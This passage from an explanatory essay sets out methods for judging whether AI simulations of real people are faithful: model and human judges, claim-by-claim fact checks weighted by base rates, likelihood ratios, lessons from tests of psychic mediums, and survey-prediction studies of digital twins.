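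Another way to check a model judge is to compare its verdicts with people's. Du and colleagues had GPT-5 and three human annotators judge the same 50 items, choosing which of four replies best fitted a person's history. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators (0.65) almost as much as they agreed with one another (0.67). In a separate 50-item task, GPT-5 and the annotators picked a social media user's real reply from four options. GPT-5 was right 60% of the time, the annotators averaged 64%, and their majority vote was right 66% of the time.

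The model was therefore about as good as the people. But the annotators didn't know the targets and had only read their posts or messages. A model that agrees with strangers may, like them, favor whatever sounds plausible. If it had agreed with the strangers in Guo and colleagues' study, it would have rated a simulation above the volunteer's own words. A model used in place of friends should agree with friends' judgments.

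A model judge may also prefer output from its own model family, according to evidence cited by Zhou and colleagues. In Du and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by 76.2% to 71.2% on multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key. When the models wrote their own replies and GPT-5 judged them, GPT-5 came first, by 48.5% to 47.9%. Writing a reply is a different skill from choosing one, so the reversal doesn't prove favouritism, but adding a second judge from another company would have been a simple precaution.

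Changing what a judge reads can show what its judgments depend on. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* built AI twins of 710 people and had them hold first conversations in pairs. The real people had also met in the same pairs and rated how much they liked each other. A language model read each simulated conversation, along with a description of one of the participants, and predicted the rating. Its predictions correlated at 0.28 with the real ratings. Giving it the wrong person's description made little difference, but giving it another pair's conversation reduced the correlation to about zero, so its predictions depended on the conversation and hardly at all on the description.

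The same check would work for a judge of fidelity. If a model gives Irene's chatbot 9 out of 10 after reading Irene's messages, and still gives it 9 after reading the Texan lawyer's emails instead, the rating doesn't measure how closely the chatbot resembles Irene.

### Recovering the profile from the text

Wigler and colleagues tested whether information about a person survives when a model turns it into a story, using a three-step method they call a round-trip evaluation. They began with 290 people who had completed several psychological scales, including a 60-item questionnaire on six broad traits such as extraversion, conscientiousness and honesty-humility.

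1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers, with some biographical facts and a note on their appearance, into a description of about 1,000 words.
2. GPT-4.1 read the description and played that person in a long interview about their life.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and filled in the questionnaire as it thought the person would.

Wigler and colleagues then compared the recovered scores with the real ones. The average correlation was 0.75, ranging from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. When people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, their two sets of scores typically correlate at about 0.89. When the scorer read the first step's description instead of the interview, the correlation was 0.88, so most of the loss occurred after the model had written the description.

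The scorer might have guessed some traits from biographical details, so the researchers also removed those details from the descriptions and had other models match each life story to one of five descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each chose correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Gemini 3 Flash reached 95%, but it had also edited the descriptions, so it may have had an advantage in matching its own wording. None of the stories closely copied the questionnaire's items.

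This is good evidence that the stories were not generic. A system that wrote the same life story for everyone would have a correlation of zero, however moving the story was. The method also requires no human judges once the profiles exist.

It does not show that a story resembles the person, because nobody compared the story with how that person would tell their own life. An exaggerated story might even score better than a faithful one, since a scorer can easily identify extraverts if the model makes them loud and sociable in every scene. Earlier studies that estimated personality from people's own words reached correlations of only 0.37 to 0.53. They used different methods, and Wigler and colleagues caution against a direct comparison, but generated stories may display traits more plainly than people do. The friends who noticed too many emojis in the Personal Imitation Game objected to the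 same kind of exaggeration.

The researchers had recordings of real conversations for 248 of the people. Models rated the stories and the conversations for ten features, such as warmth, vulnerability and humour. For nine of the ten, people whose stories scored higher also tended to score higher in conversation, but the correlations averaged only 0.18, which means that a feature of the story accounts for about 3% of the variation in the same feature of the conversation. The correlations may be weak partly because the conversations lasted only three minutes and the models did not rate them very consistently.

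Models also have a default personality. When Wigler and colleagues gave them no profile, they scored about 5 out of 5 for honesty-humility and conscientiousness, and close to the minimum for emotionality. Two scoring models from different companies had almost exactly the same biases, so adding a second model judge would not have corrected them. A high correlation would not reveal the problem either. If every simulated person scored exactly one point higher on honesty than the original, the correlation for honesty would still be 1. The descriptions in the first step scored half a point too high on honesty-humility. Reporting the average error for each trait alongside the correlation would reveal this bias, as would running the system once with an empty profile.

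## Checking statements against facts and allowing for how common they are

Judges report how a simulation seems to them, but many of its statements are true or false whatever a judge thinks, such as the statement that Irene kept Welsh cakes in a tin under the bunk. An evaluator can check such statements in four steps: split the output into single claims, decide what would make each one true, look up the answer in a record or ask somebody who knows, and weight each claim by how few other people it fits. These steps are best done in order, because an evaluator who already knows the facts can easily split and interpret the text to match them.

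### Splitting the output into claims

Suppose Irene's chatbot writes, "I was up at five every morning for the school kitchen, and your grandad never once made me a cup of tea." The sentence contains three claims, about her job, her hours and her husband. If the evaluator scores it as a whole, her grandson may approve it based only on the claim about her job.

Computer scientists already check long texts this way. FActScore uses a language model to break a text into short factual claims, then measures the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a text can score well on such measures while conveying almost nothing. A biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is a human gets a perfect score. Models the researchers trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily scored above 80%.

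Their remedy is a filter that weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only generalities, such as that the subject is a famous person. It then selects the claims with the greatest total weight, leaving out any claim that follows from another. From a text about the astronaut Michael Collins, it would keep "the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" and drop "a pilot".

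Splitting a statement into parts can also hide mistakes. If a statement says that a single coin toss landed both heads and tails, a checker who splits it in two will find one half true and award 50%, even though the whole statement is impossible. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) contains a subtler case, a paragraph about Dick Hanley that mixes up two men of that name, a swimmer and a man from American football. Wikipedia supports every claim in it, so the paragraph scores 100%. Families reuse names too, so each claim on the evaluator's list should identify the person it is about.

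### Deciding in advance what would count as true

In Schwartz's six-sitter test, the medium Laurie Campbell mentioned yellow and white while talking about a woman who spent all her time in the kitchen. George Dalzell, the sitter, took this as a correct description of the outside of his family's summer cottage, which was yellow with white trim. But Campbell had also mentioned a house and then weathered greys and blues. Hyman points out that she would have got credit for those colours if the cottage had been grey and blue.

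Sitters can interpret names just as loosely. In an earlier reading, Campbell offered a name like Talya, Tiya or Tilya, and Dalzell recognised a friend called Tallia. Hyman lists other names that a generous sitter might have accepted, including Tina, Tony and Natalie.

An evaluator can prevent this by writing a rule for each claim before anyone looks up the facts. If Irene's chatbot wrote that she left Swansea at nineteen, the evaluator must decide whether eighteen or twenty is close enough, and whether a year at college in Cardiff counts as leaving. The person who writes the rules should not know the answers. If no rule is possible, as with "I always felt things deeply", the claim should stay out of the factual score.

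### Checking the answer

Schwartz argued that his sitters were unlikely to say yes to a statement they knew was false. Yet one of his best sitters kept agreeing with a medium, John Edward, who believed that her husband was dead, while the husband sat in the next room. The husband died in an accident some months later, and Schwartz suggested that Edward might have foreseen it. Whatever the reason for her answers, they were wrong when she gave them. A scorer who relied on her agreement, without checking whether her husband was alive, would have recorded a hit.

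Records from before the test, such as letters, certificates, photographs and dated messages, are usually the best evidence. Where there are none, the evaluator can ask a third party, but the way they ask can affect the answer. After one reading, Dalzell telephoned his late partner's parents in Germany and learned that an old abbey church stood by the river on the way to their house, much as Campbell had described. Hyman wanted to know which language they had spoken, how well each of them knew it, and whether Dalzell had asked leading questions. He thought the experimenters should have made the call themselves.

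To check the detail about the biscuit tin, someone who hasn't read the chat could ask Irene's daughter, who should not have read it either, "Where did your mother keep the cakes in the caravan?" That is better than asking "Did she keep them in a tin under the bunk?", because the daughter might say yes out of politeness or because it sounds like her mother.

Some claims will remain unresolved, and the evaluator should leave them out of the score and report how many there are. Leaving out Irene's sister makes a simulation incomplete, which is different from making a mistake such as sending Irene on a camping holiday she would have hated. *An experimental test of psychic detection* (Wiseman, West and Stemman, 1996) recounts a criticism that a 1979 study by the Los Angeles police gave a psychic who did not mention a victim's sex the same mark as one who got it wrong.

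### How many people does the statement fit?

In March 1994, the psychologist Susan Blackmore published ten statements in the Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, and asked readers which were true of them. They were the sort of thing a psychic might say. According to her *A Newspaper Survey* (1997), 6,238 people sent usable replies. About 34% reported a scar on the left knee, 21% had someone called Jack in the family, and 27% had been to France in the past year. Nearly 30% owned a recording of Handel's *Water Music*. (Wiseman and O'Keeffe put the share with a Jack at more than a quarter, citing an earlier conference paper, but the published article gives 21%.)

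A medium who mentioned a scarred left knee could easily impress a sitter, although the statement fits one reader in three. The exact figures apply only to the Telegraph readers who chose to reply, more than half of whom were 55 or older. University students, for example, may be less likely to own a copy of the *Water Music*.

People overestimated how many of the statements would be true of somebody else, though Blackmore had expected them to underestimate. They thought a stranger would say yes to 3.6 of the ten on average, but they said yes to only 2.4 themselves. People may still overestimate how unusual they are in other respects, as Forer thought they did with their private doubts, but an evaluator can't rely on guesswork for base rates.

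Believers in extrasensory perception said yes to more statements than non-believers (2.56 against 2.23), and the largest difference was for the statement about a knee scar. Blackmore could not tell whether believers had more scars or counted fainter ones. If they counted fainter ones, two people with identical knees would give a medium different scores. The evaluator should therefore use the same rule to decide whether a claim is true of the target and to count the other people it fits.

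Like the decoys, the people used for the base rate should resemble the target. Few British people say "cariad", but it is much more common among older women in South Wales. The three families who supplied decoys are too few to estimate the base rate, since a detail that fits one person in fifty will usually be absent from all three.

### Weighing hits and misses

A likelihood ratio combines a claim's result with its base rate. It compares how probable the result is under two explanations. Suppose a faithful simulation would be right about 90% of claims of a certain kind, while a generic one would be right only as often as the claim is true of the population. If the base rate is *b*, then:

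- a hit counts 0.9/*b* in favour of the faithful simulation;
- a miss counts 0.1/(1 − *b*), which is less than 1 and so counts against it.

| Share of people the claim fits | A hit favours a faithful simulation by | A miss favours a generic one by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 34% (scar on left knee) | 2.6 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 21% (a Jack in the family) | 4.3 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 |
| 2% | 45 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 |

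A claim that fits nine people in ten doesn't help us distinguish a faithful simulation from a generic one, because both would usually get it right. For a claim as common as the scar, one miss cancels about two hits. For a claim that fits 2% of people, a hit counts much more than a miss, because a generic simulation would almost never get it right, whereas a faithful one still makes some mistakes. Jiang and colleagues weight claims using the same idea. If we assume that a faithful simulation is never wrong, a hit counts 1/*b*, and the logarithm of 1/*b* is the standard measure of how surprising a claim is.

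These ratios are not the probability that a simulation is faithful, which also depends on how likely that seemed beforehand. Someone who initially thought that one such product in a hundred was faithful should put the chance at about 31% after a single hit with a ratio of 45 to 1.

In the earlier conversation about holidays, Irene's chatbot introduced four factual claims of its own, and two were correct. The base rates below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

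| Claim | Base rate | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family spent summers by the sea | 0.50 | Hit | 1.8 |
| Irene's sister came too | 0.30 | Miss | 1/7 |
| The grandson learned to swim there | 0.20 | Miss | 1/8 |
| Irene kept Welsh cakes in a tin under the bunk | 0.02 | Hit | 45 |

The product of the ratios is 1.8 × 1/7 × 1/8 × 45, or about 1.4. The tin is strong evidence, but the two mistakes almost cancel it out.

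This assumes that a faithful simulation is right 90% of the time. If we instead compare the generic chatbot with a simulation that is right only half the time, the same four results favour the simulation by about 11 to 1. Such a simulation might have found the tin in Irene's messages and made up the rest, so it would contain real information about her and still be unreliable. The evaluator should choose the 90% figure, or another one, before seeing the results, and report how the answer changes with other reasonable figures.

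The ratios can be multiplied only if the claims are independent, meaning that knowing whether one is true doesn't change the chance that another is. Suppose 2% of women of Irene's age had worked as school cooks and 5% had held a food hygiene certificate. If the chatbot gets both right, multiplying gives 45 × 18, or 810 to 1. But if nine in ten school cooks had held the certificate, a chatbot that knew only about the job would probably get the certificate right too. The certificate's base rate among school cooks is 0.9, so the ratio for the second claim is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the total stays at 45 to 1.

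The same is true of misses. If the builder attached the wrong birth certificate to Irene's file, the chatbot may get her age, birthplace and mother's maiden name wrong, but these three errors count as one mistake.

### Odds calculated after the event

Schwartz multiplied probabilities to argue that his mediums could not have been guessing, and in one case he got odds of 1 in 2.6 trillion. To show the problem with this method, Hyman did a similar calculation for the "Big H" reading, in which a sitter had recognised her late husband Henry. He assigned a chance of 1/2 to the man's sex, 1/2 to his being dead, 1/6 to his being the sitter's husband, 1/12 to the month of his death, 1/15 to his name and 1/20 to his friends calling him big. The product is 1 in 86,400.

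But Hyman had also found that the reading fitted his own father, and he could have produced equally impressive odds for those matches. The product gives the chance of one particular set of matches, chosen after the sitter had found them. She could have accepted many others, such as a dog called Hank for the letters H and N.

Suppose a reading contains 40 unrelated statements, each true of one person in ten, and four of them fit the sitter. Somebody guessing blindly would get four right on average, and at least four right more than half the time. The chance of getting those particular four right is only 1 in 10,000, but that figure leaves out the 36 misses. In a likelihood ratio that uses the 90% assumption, each hit would count 9 to 1 in the medium's favour and each miss 9 to 1 against.

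Schwartz conceded in his reply that those details would fit Hyman's father, but said many other details in the reading fitted only the sitter. He also cited a reading in which Edward described a dead grandmother's two large poodles, one black and one white, and said the white one "tore up the house". That is a much better kind of evidence than the month of May, because few grandmothers had such dogs. But Schwartz chose the example from his published readings after the sitter had accepted it, and he had no independent check on the poodles. To judge this example, we would also need to know how many equally odd details were wrong.

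Hyman accepted, with some reservations, that multiplying probabilities could be justified for the questions Schwartz had put to undergraduates. Each question had one right answer, so the researchers could have estimated the chance of guessing it, and they would have counted every question whether or not the student got it right.

### A test scored against solved crimes

Wiseman, West and Stemman tested three psychics in this way for a television documentary, with three psychology students as a comparison. One psychic claimed to foresee crimes in his dreams, and the Hertfordshire police had said they took him seriously.

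All six handled three objects, each from a different crime that the police had solved, and said whatever came to mind. They then received 18 statements in random order and picked the six they thought were true of each crime. The researchers had written six statements for each crime, making sure they were true of that crime and false of the other two. Most concerned odd details that nobody could have predicted from the usual pattern of such crimes.

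Guessing would give two correct choices out of six. The psychics averaged 2.1 and the students 2.3, and nobody did significantly better than chance. Because one choice could affect another, the researchers used a statistical test that did not assume the choices were independent.

A psychic might still have said something accurate that wasn't on the list, so the researchers had one person split the spoken comments into separate statements, and two others read about the crimes and rate each statement's accuracy from 1 to 7. The psychics made 39 statements, with an average rating of 3.8, and the students made 20, with an average of 5.6. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. It also doesn't show that the students had more insight, because people can get a higher average by sticking to safe remarks. For instance, one object was a scarf, and most participants correctly linked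 it to a strangling.

When the researchers revealed the facts, the students thought they had done badly, but all three psychics thought they had done well. The psychic known to the police said he had identified the "fundamental theme" of one crime, the rape and murder of a woman. He did not recall naming the wrong street and describing the wrong killer. Soon afterwards he told a television audience that he had proved his abilities in a laboratory.

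Three psychics are too few to settle whether anyone can do this. But the answers existed before the test and did not depend on anyone's feeling of recognition. The same format would work for simulations. An evaluator could write six checkable facts about each of three people and have each person's simulation choose, from all eighteen, the six that are true of that person.

### Where a correct answer came from

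A correct answer may also reach the simulation by a route the evaluator overlooked. Wiseman and O'Keeffe note that in Schwartz's first experiment, the researcher Linda Russek knew one of the sitters and chatted with the mediums in a courtyard behind the laboratory. The only safeguard was a rule against discussing the sessions.

This kind of leakage is usually easier to trace in a simulation. The fact may be in the prompt, in the archive the builder supplied, or in public text the system can look up, such as an obituary or a company biography. Or the model may have learned it in training, which is likely if the target is well known. An AI double of Jeremy Allaire, the Circle chief executive, might give his views on digital currency correctly without using any internal messages, because he has shared them on podcasts for years.

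The evaluator can search the prompt and archive for each fact, and ask the same model the same questions with only the target's name and public information. If the model still gets a fact right, its original answer is no evidence that the private data made a difference. If the model's success rate on such questions without the private data is higher than the base rate, the evaluator can use that rate instead in the likelihood ratio.

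Repeating a fact that the builder supplied is useful, since a family may want a chatbot that remembers the caravan, but it doesn't show that the system can work out something new about the target. Retrieval and inference therefore need separate scores. Suppose Irene's messages say that families should live near each other but never mention her grandson's job in Toronto. A chatbot that repeats her view about families has retrieved it, while one that works out that she would have been unhappy about the job has made an inference. If one of her messages said "I'd hate him to go to Toronto", the same answer would be retrieval.

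*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) builds two versions of each twin. The first receives the person's scores on five broad personality traits and then fills in a personality questionnaire. The second has to infer the person's traits from their posts. Matching answers from the first would show that it understands what the scores mean, but only the second could show that it had discovered anything about the person.

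An answer that appears nowhere in the prompt may still come close to repeating something in it. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, profiles of 14,000 real participants in a European survey and had them answer 15 attitude questions as those people. The profile item closest in meaning to the question tended to influence the answer most. For example, a stated concern for the environment largely shaped the answers about climate change.

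They also tried masking, which means removing items from the profile and asking the questions again. Removing the three most influential items cut the profile's effect on the answers by about half. When they removed only the most influential item, the next most influential one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

An evaluator could do the same with Irene's chatbot by deleting every message about families living close together and asking about Toronto again. If the answer changes to cheerful encouragement, the chatbot was probably relying on those messages. If it stays the same, the chatbot may have inferred Irene's view from other things she wrote, or it may have fallen back on what grandmothers usually think. Suchecki and Florès found that models often fell back on typical views. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with the same profile,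 but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. A masked test therefore needs questions on which the target is known to differ from similar people.

### Scoring each sentence against a profile

Some researchers split a simulation's output into small pieces but compare the pieces with a written description instead of with facts. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, told 12 language models to take on personalities such as "an introverted person" and to answer interview questions, write essays and write social media posts. GPT-4o then rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait. The researchers calculated three scores:

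- accuracy, the share of sentences that fall in the intended third of the scale;
- internal consistency, which is higher when the sentences in one text have similar ratings;
- retest consistency, which is higher when repeated attempts at the same task produce a similar spread of ratings.

This can reveal problems that an overall rating misses. Two essays by someone "neither extroverted nor introverted" both averaged out as neutral. In the first, the writer had coffee, did some work and talked to a few people. In the second, the writer loved bouncing ideas around with friends, then suddenly wanted to be alone, then went out and regretted it. The first essay got full marks for accuracy and internal consistency, while the second scored 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for internal consistency.

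The models had most trouble with personalities that were moderate or unflattering. When GPT-4o wrote social media posts, 95% of its sentences fitted the profile for desirable traits such as agreeableness, 43% for their opposites, and 19% for levels in between. GPT-4o also scored the sentences, but six people who compared 250 pairs of sentences mostly agreed with its ratings. A simulation of a careless or bad-tempered personality will probably be nicer than intended.

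However, the targets were 15 short descriptions, such as "a careless person", rather than real people, so the scores show only how well a text keeps to its description. If the description of a real person is wrong, a simulation that follows it perfectly will be wrong too. Real people are also less consistent than a one-line profile. Someone who loves company at lunch but wants to be alone by four o'clock might recognise themselves in the essay that scored 0.

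A sentence can also fit someone's personality and still be false. The chatbot's line about leaving Swansea at nineteen and never looking back would get a high rating for boldness, and Irene may well have been bold, but neither half of the line is true.

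## Comparing predicted answers with the person's own answers

An evaluator can also test a simulation by having it predict the target's answers to new questions and counting how many predictions match. The target's real answers are called withheld answers because the evaluator keeps them from the simulation until it has made its predictions. This test doesn't require a written profile or anyone's impression of it.

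The number of matches means little without a generic baseline and a retest benchmark. The baseline is the number of matches from giving the most common answer to every question, which requires no information about the individual. Because people change their answers, the benchmark is the number of answers the person repeats when taking the survey again. Suppose a simulation matches 70 of a man's 100 answers, the most common answers match 65, and he repeats 80 of his answers two weeks later. His personal data has added only five matches, a third of the 15 between the baseline and the benchmark.

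### A survey of 1,052 people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this design with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life, work, health and politics. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality questionnaire and played five games for money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers first ran the simulations on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for a November 2026 revision of the paper. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

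For each survey question, the model read the person's data and chose one of the answer options. If the data included survey answers, the researchers first removed the answer the model had to predict. They also dropped 27 questions that the interviewer had asked in much the same words, because the interview could have revealed the answers. This left 150 questions.

| Method | Answers matched | As a share of the retest score | Share of the gap between commonest answer and retest |
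|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | Below zero |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The combined simulation, which used both the interview and the surveys, matched 72.8% of answers. Since 72.8/79.5 is 0.92, a company could advertise it as 92% as accurate as the people themselves. The 85% that made the first version of the study well known was a ratio of this kind. But predicting the most common answer for everyone gives 59.3/79.5, or 75%, without any information about the individual. The last column of the table therefore shows how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% each simulation covers. For the combined simulation, this is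 (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5/20.2, or about two thirds.

Two thirds is a good result, and the interview clearly contributed to it. Predictions based on a person's age, gender, race and politics were only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Predictions based on a paragraph people had written about themselves were no better, at 59.7%. A simulation built only from a short biography is therefore unlikely to do much better than that guess.

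The interview helped partly because the simulation could find some of the answers in the transcript. Claude read 200 of the transcripts and judged that people had stated their answers to about 10% of the questions and implied their answers to another 31%. One man had told the interviewer that he usually voted in every election, so he very likely voted in 2016. But the interview simulation also did about five points better than the demographic one on questions whose answers people had neither stated nor clearly implied.

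Besides the most common answer, an ordinary statistical model can serve as a baseline. Park and colleagues trained one on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. It predicted a person's answer from their demographics and other survey answers, and matched 72.6%, almost the same as the combined simulation. With only 200 other people's answers, it reached 69.8%. A firm that has already asked 200 people a question may therefore not need a language model to predict everyone else's answers. Unlike the statistical model, the simulation can also predict answers to a question that nobody has been asked yet.

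The average match rate can also be high because some questions are easy to predict. On questions about facts and behaviour, the demographic simulation matched 65% of answers, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.08, barely above chance. The combined simulation matched 81% with a kappa of 0.49, and the participants themselves matched 85% with a kappa of 0.63.

### How steady the person's own answers are

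A simulation can score higher than the retest benchmark. Suppose a woman answers yes to a question 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A simulation that always answers yes will match her answer 70% of the time, even though it doesn't capture her changes of mood.

Simulations tend to be more consistent than people. When the researchers ran the combined simulation twice for 200 participants, it gave the same answer 95% of the time, while the participants repeated 80% of their own answers. Someone who uses a digital twin to study how opinions waver would therefore underestimate how much they do.

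The benchmark also depends on how much time passes between the two surveys. For 131 of the survey questions, participants' answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.81 on average. Earlier researchers, using surveys two years apart, had estimated the reliability of the same questions at 0.73. Some participants may have remembered their first answers, which would raise the benchmark and make the simulations look a little worse by comparison. A family that expects a simulation to represent someone for ten years needs to know how much that person's opinions change over years, which a two-week retest can't measure.

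Some groups also answer less consistently than others when retested. The demographic simulation's accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the education groups it predicted best and worst, and the combined simulation's by 2.7. The participants' own retest scores differed by 3.5. People who had not finished high school were the hardest to predict, but they also changed more of their answers than the other education groups. Evaluators comparing groups should calculate a separate retest benchmark for each.

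### Nineteen studies in which personal data added little

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used a panel whose members had each answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, and made a digital twin of each person by putting those answers into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

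Their accuracy score gives partial credit for close answers. It is calculated by dividing the average distance between the person's answers and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
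|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were 75% accurate, but random answers score 63%, because a random point on a scale is seldom very far from the right one. With no personal data, the model beat random answers by 10.5 percentage points, which is 88% of the full twins' 11.9-point advantage. The difference between the full twins and the demographic twins was small enough to be due to chance.

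The twins' answers were also closer, on average, to the answers the model gave without personal data than to those of the people they represented. The average differences were 0.175 and 0.252, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The newer model does not seem to explain the difference between the two studies, because it helped the simpler simulations just as much. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, both the demographic and the combined simulations improved by about four points, so the combined simulation's lead stayed at about 12 points. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that performance was modest at best.

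The fit between the data and the questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues interviewed people at length about their lives and opinions, then tested them on lasting opinions and facts about their lives. Their combined simulation could also use answers to neighbouring questions in the same survey. For example, when it predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, it had their view of sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. The 500 questions in the other study covered many topics, but a personality score and some puzzles reveal less about how a person will react to an algorithm that screens job applicants. Personal data also made no clear improvement when Park and colleagues tested people on economic games, which their interviews hardly covered.

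The studies also scored answers differently. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues gave credit for being close. Their correlations of 0.86 and 0.20 aren't directly comparable either. Park and colleagues got 0.86 for the combined simulation by comparing its five personality trait scores with the person's own, separately for each person. Peng and colleagues took one outcome at a time and calculated the correlation across different people.

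### Why the average person scores well

In this invented example, three people rate four statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Every simulation gives the average answer to each statement.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cara | Each person's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I keep my promises | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I enjoy parties | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| I would steal from a friend | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
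| I like my work | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The simulations match six of the 12 answers exactly and miss the other six by one point each. The average error is half a point on a scale with a range of four, so the accuracy score used by Peng and colleagues would be 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.875.

Correlating across statements also makes the simulations look more accurate than they are. The correlation is 0.90 for Ana, 0.97 for Ben and 0.75 for Cara, mainly because all three would rather keep a promise than steal from a friend. If we instead correlate across people for one statement, the simulations don't predict how people differ. They give all three people a 3 for parties, although Cara enjoys parties much more than Ana does. When the simulated answers are all the same, the correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero.

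The direction of the correlation also makes a large difference in real data. The interview simulations of Park and colleagues correlated with people's personality scores at 0.83 across traits within each person, but at only 0.56 across people within each trait. The corresponding retest correlations were 0.95 and 0.86. So the gap between 0.86 and 0.20 exaggerates how much the two studies disagree, although 0.56 is still well above 0.20. Correlating across people is better for predicting which customers will buy something or which voters will change sides.

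A simulation can also get better at distinguishing people without getting closer to their answers. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins built from full data might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. In one of the 19 studies, full data raised the correlation for a similar question from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

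The psychologist Lee Cronbach described the underlying problem in 1955, when researchers were scoring how well people judged one another. He showed that a single accuracy score mixes four components:

- elevation, whether the predictions are too high or too low overall;
- stereotype accuracy, whether they show which statements people in general agree with most;
- differential elevation, whether they show which people give higher answers overall;
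- differential accuracy, whether they show which people are unusually high or low on which statements.

The invented simulations get the first two exactly right. Their answers average 3, the same as the people's, and they rank the statements in the same order as the group. They get nothing right on the other two. Ben's own answers average 3.25 and Cara's 2.75, but both simulations average 3, and neither simulation shows that Cara is the one who likes parties.

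Psychologists now often use a simpler distinction between normative accuracy, which is how well a description matches the average person, and distinctive accuracy, which is how well it matches the ways someone differs from the average. Ana is one point above average on promises and one point below on parties. Her simulation puts her at the average on both, so it has no distinctive accuracy.

Barnum statements succeed through normative accuracy, which means they are true of most people. Much of what a generic chatbot says about a grandmother is accurate in the same way. Knowing what most people are like does improve a simulation, since one that expected most people to steal from their friends would be worse than one that didn't. But a simulation of anyone would get the same credit for that knowledge, whereas fidelity requires distinctive accuracy, which means correctly predicting how a particular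 person differs from the average.

Cronbach and Goldine Gleser also worked out how to split the error in one person's profile into its level, its spread and its pattern, and Park and colleagues applied this to the personality scores. Simulations built from interviews and those built from surveys were about equally good at the pattern, which is which of a person's traits were high and which were low (correlations of 0.83 and 0.82). But the interview simulations missed the actual scores by an average of 0.57 points, compared with 0.49 for the survey simulations. They exaggerated the differences between people's high and low traits, and they misjudged the overall level more. Rescaling the scores might correct the exaggeration, but it won't help if the simulation has mistaken a shy person for a sociable one.

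### Scoring against somebody else's answers

A shuffled-profile control measures distinctive accuracy directly. The evaluator scores each simulation against its own target's answers, then against other people's answers. If the simulation depends on its target's data, the first score should be higher.

Suppose a company's twins match, on average, 70 of 100 answers from their own targets and 62 from a random other customer. Only eight of the 70 matches depend on whose data the twin received. The company could repeat the comparison using other customers of the same age, sex, region and politics as the target. If the twins match 67 of those customers' answers, three of the 70 matches depend on something more specific to the person than those four traits. With enough customers, a permutation test like the one for blind ratings can show whether that difference of three could be due to chance.

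This control takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator already has all the answers and only has to pair them differently. It also works when nobody knows the most common answer in the population. And it is fairer than comparing a full simulation with a model that has no personal data, because a long transcript might make a model's answers more realistic in general, whoever the transcript came from. In that case, the full simulation would beat the model without personal data even if it captured nothing specific to its target, but it would do equally well with the wrong person's transcript.

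Scoring the same predictions against different people doesn't show which part of the profile mattered. The evaluator still needs masking for that.

In a related comparison for 200 participants, Park and colleagues checked whether each simulation was closer to its target or to a generic simulation, which had no information about anybody. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. For the combined simulation, the figures were 64% and 73%. When the combined simulation departed from the generic answer, it matched the person's answer 67% of the time. This result is better evidence that it used the participants' data than the 72.8% accuracy figure, because a simulation of the average person could not have achieved it.

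### People far from the average

A model can keep its average error low by predicting answers near the middle, but its errors are then largest for unusual people. Families and friends may value a simulation because the person was unusual.

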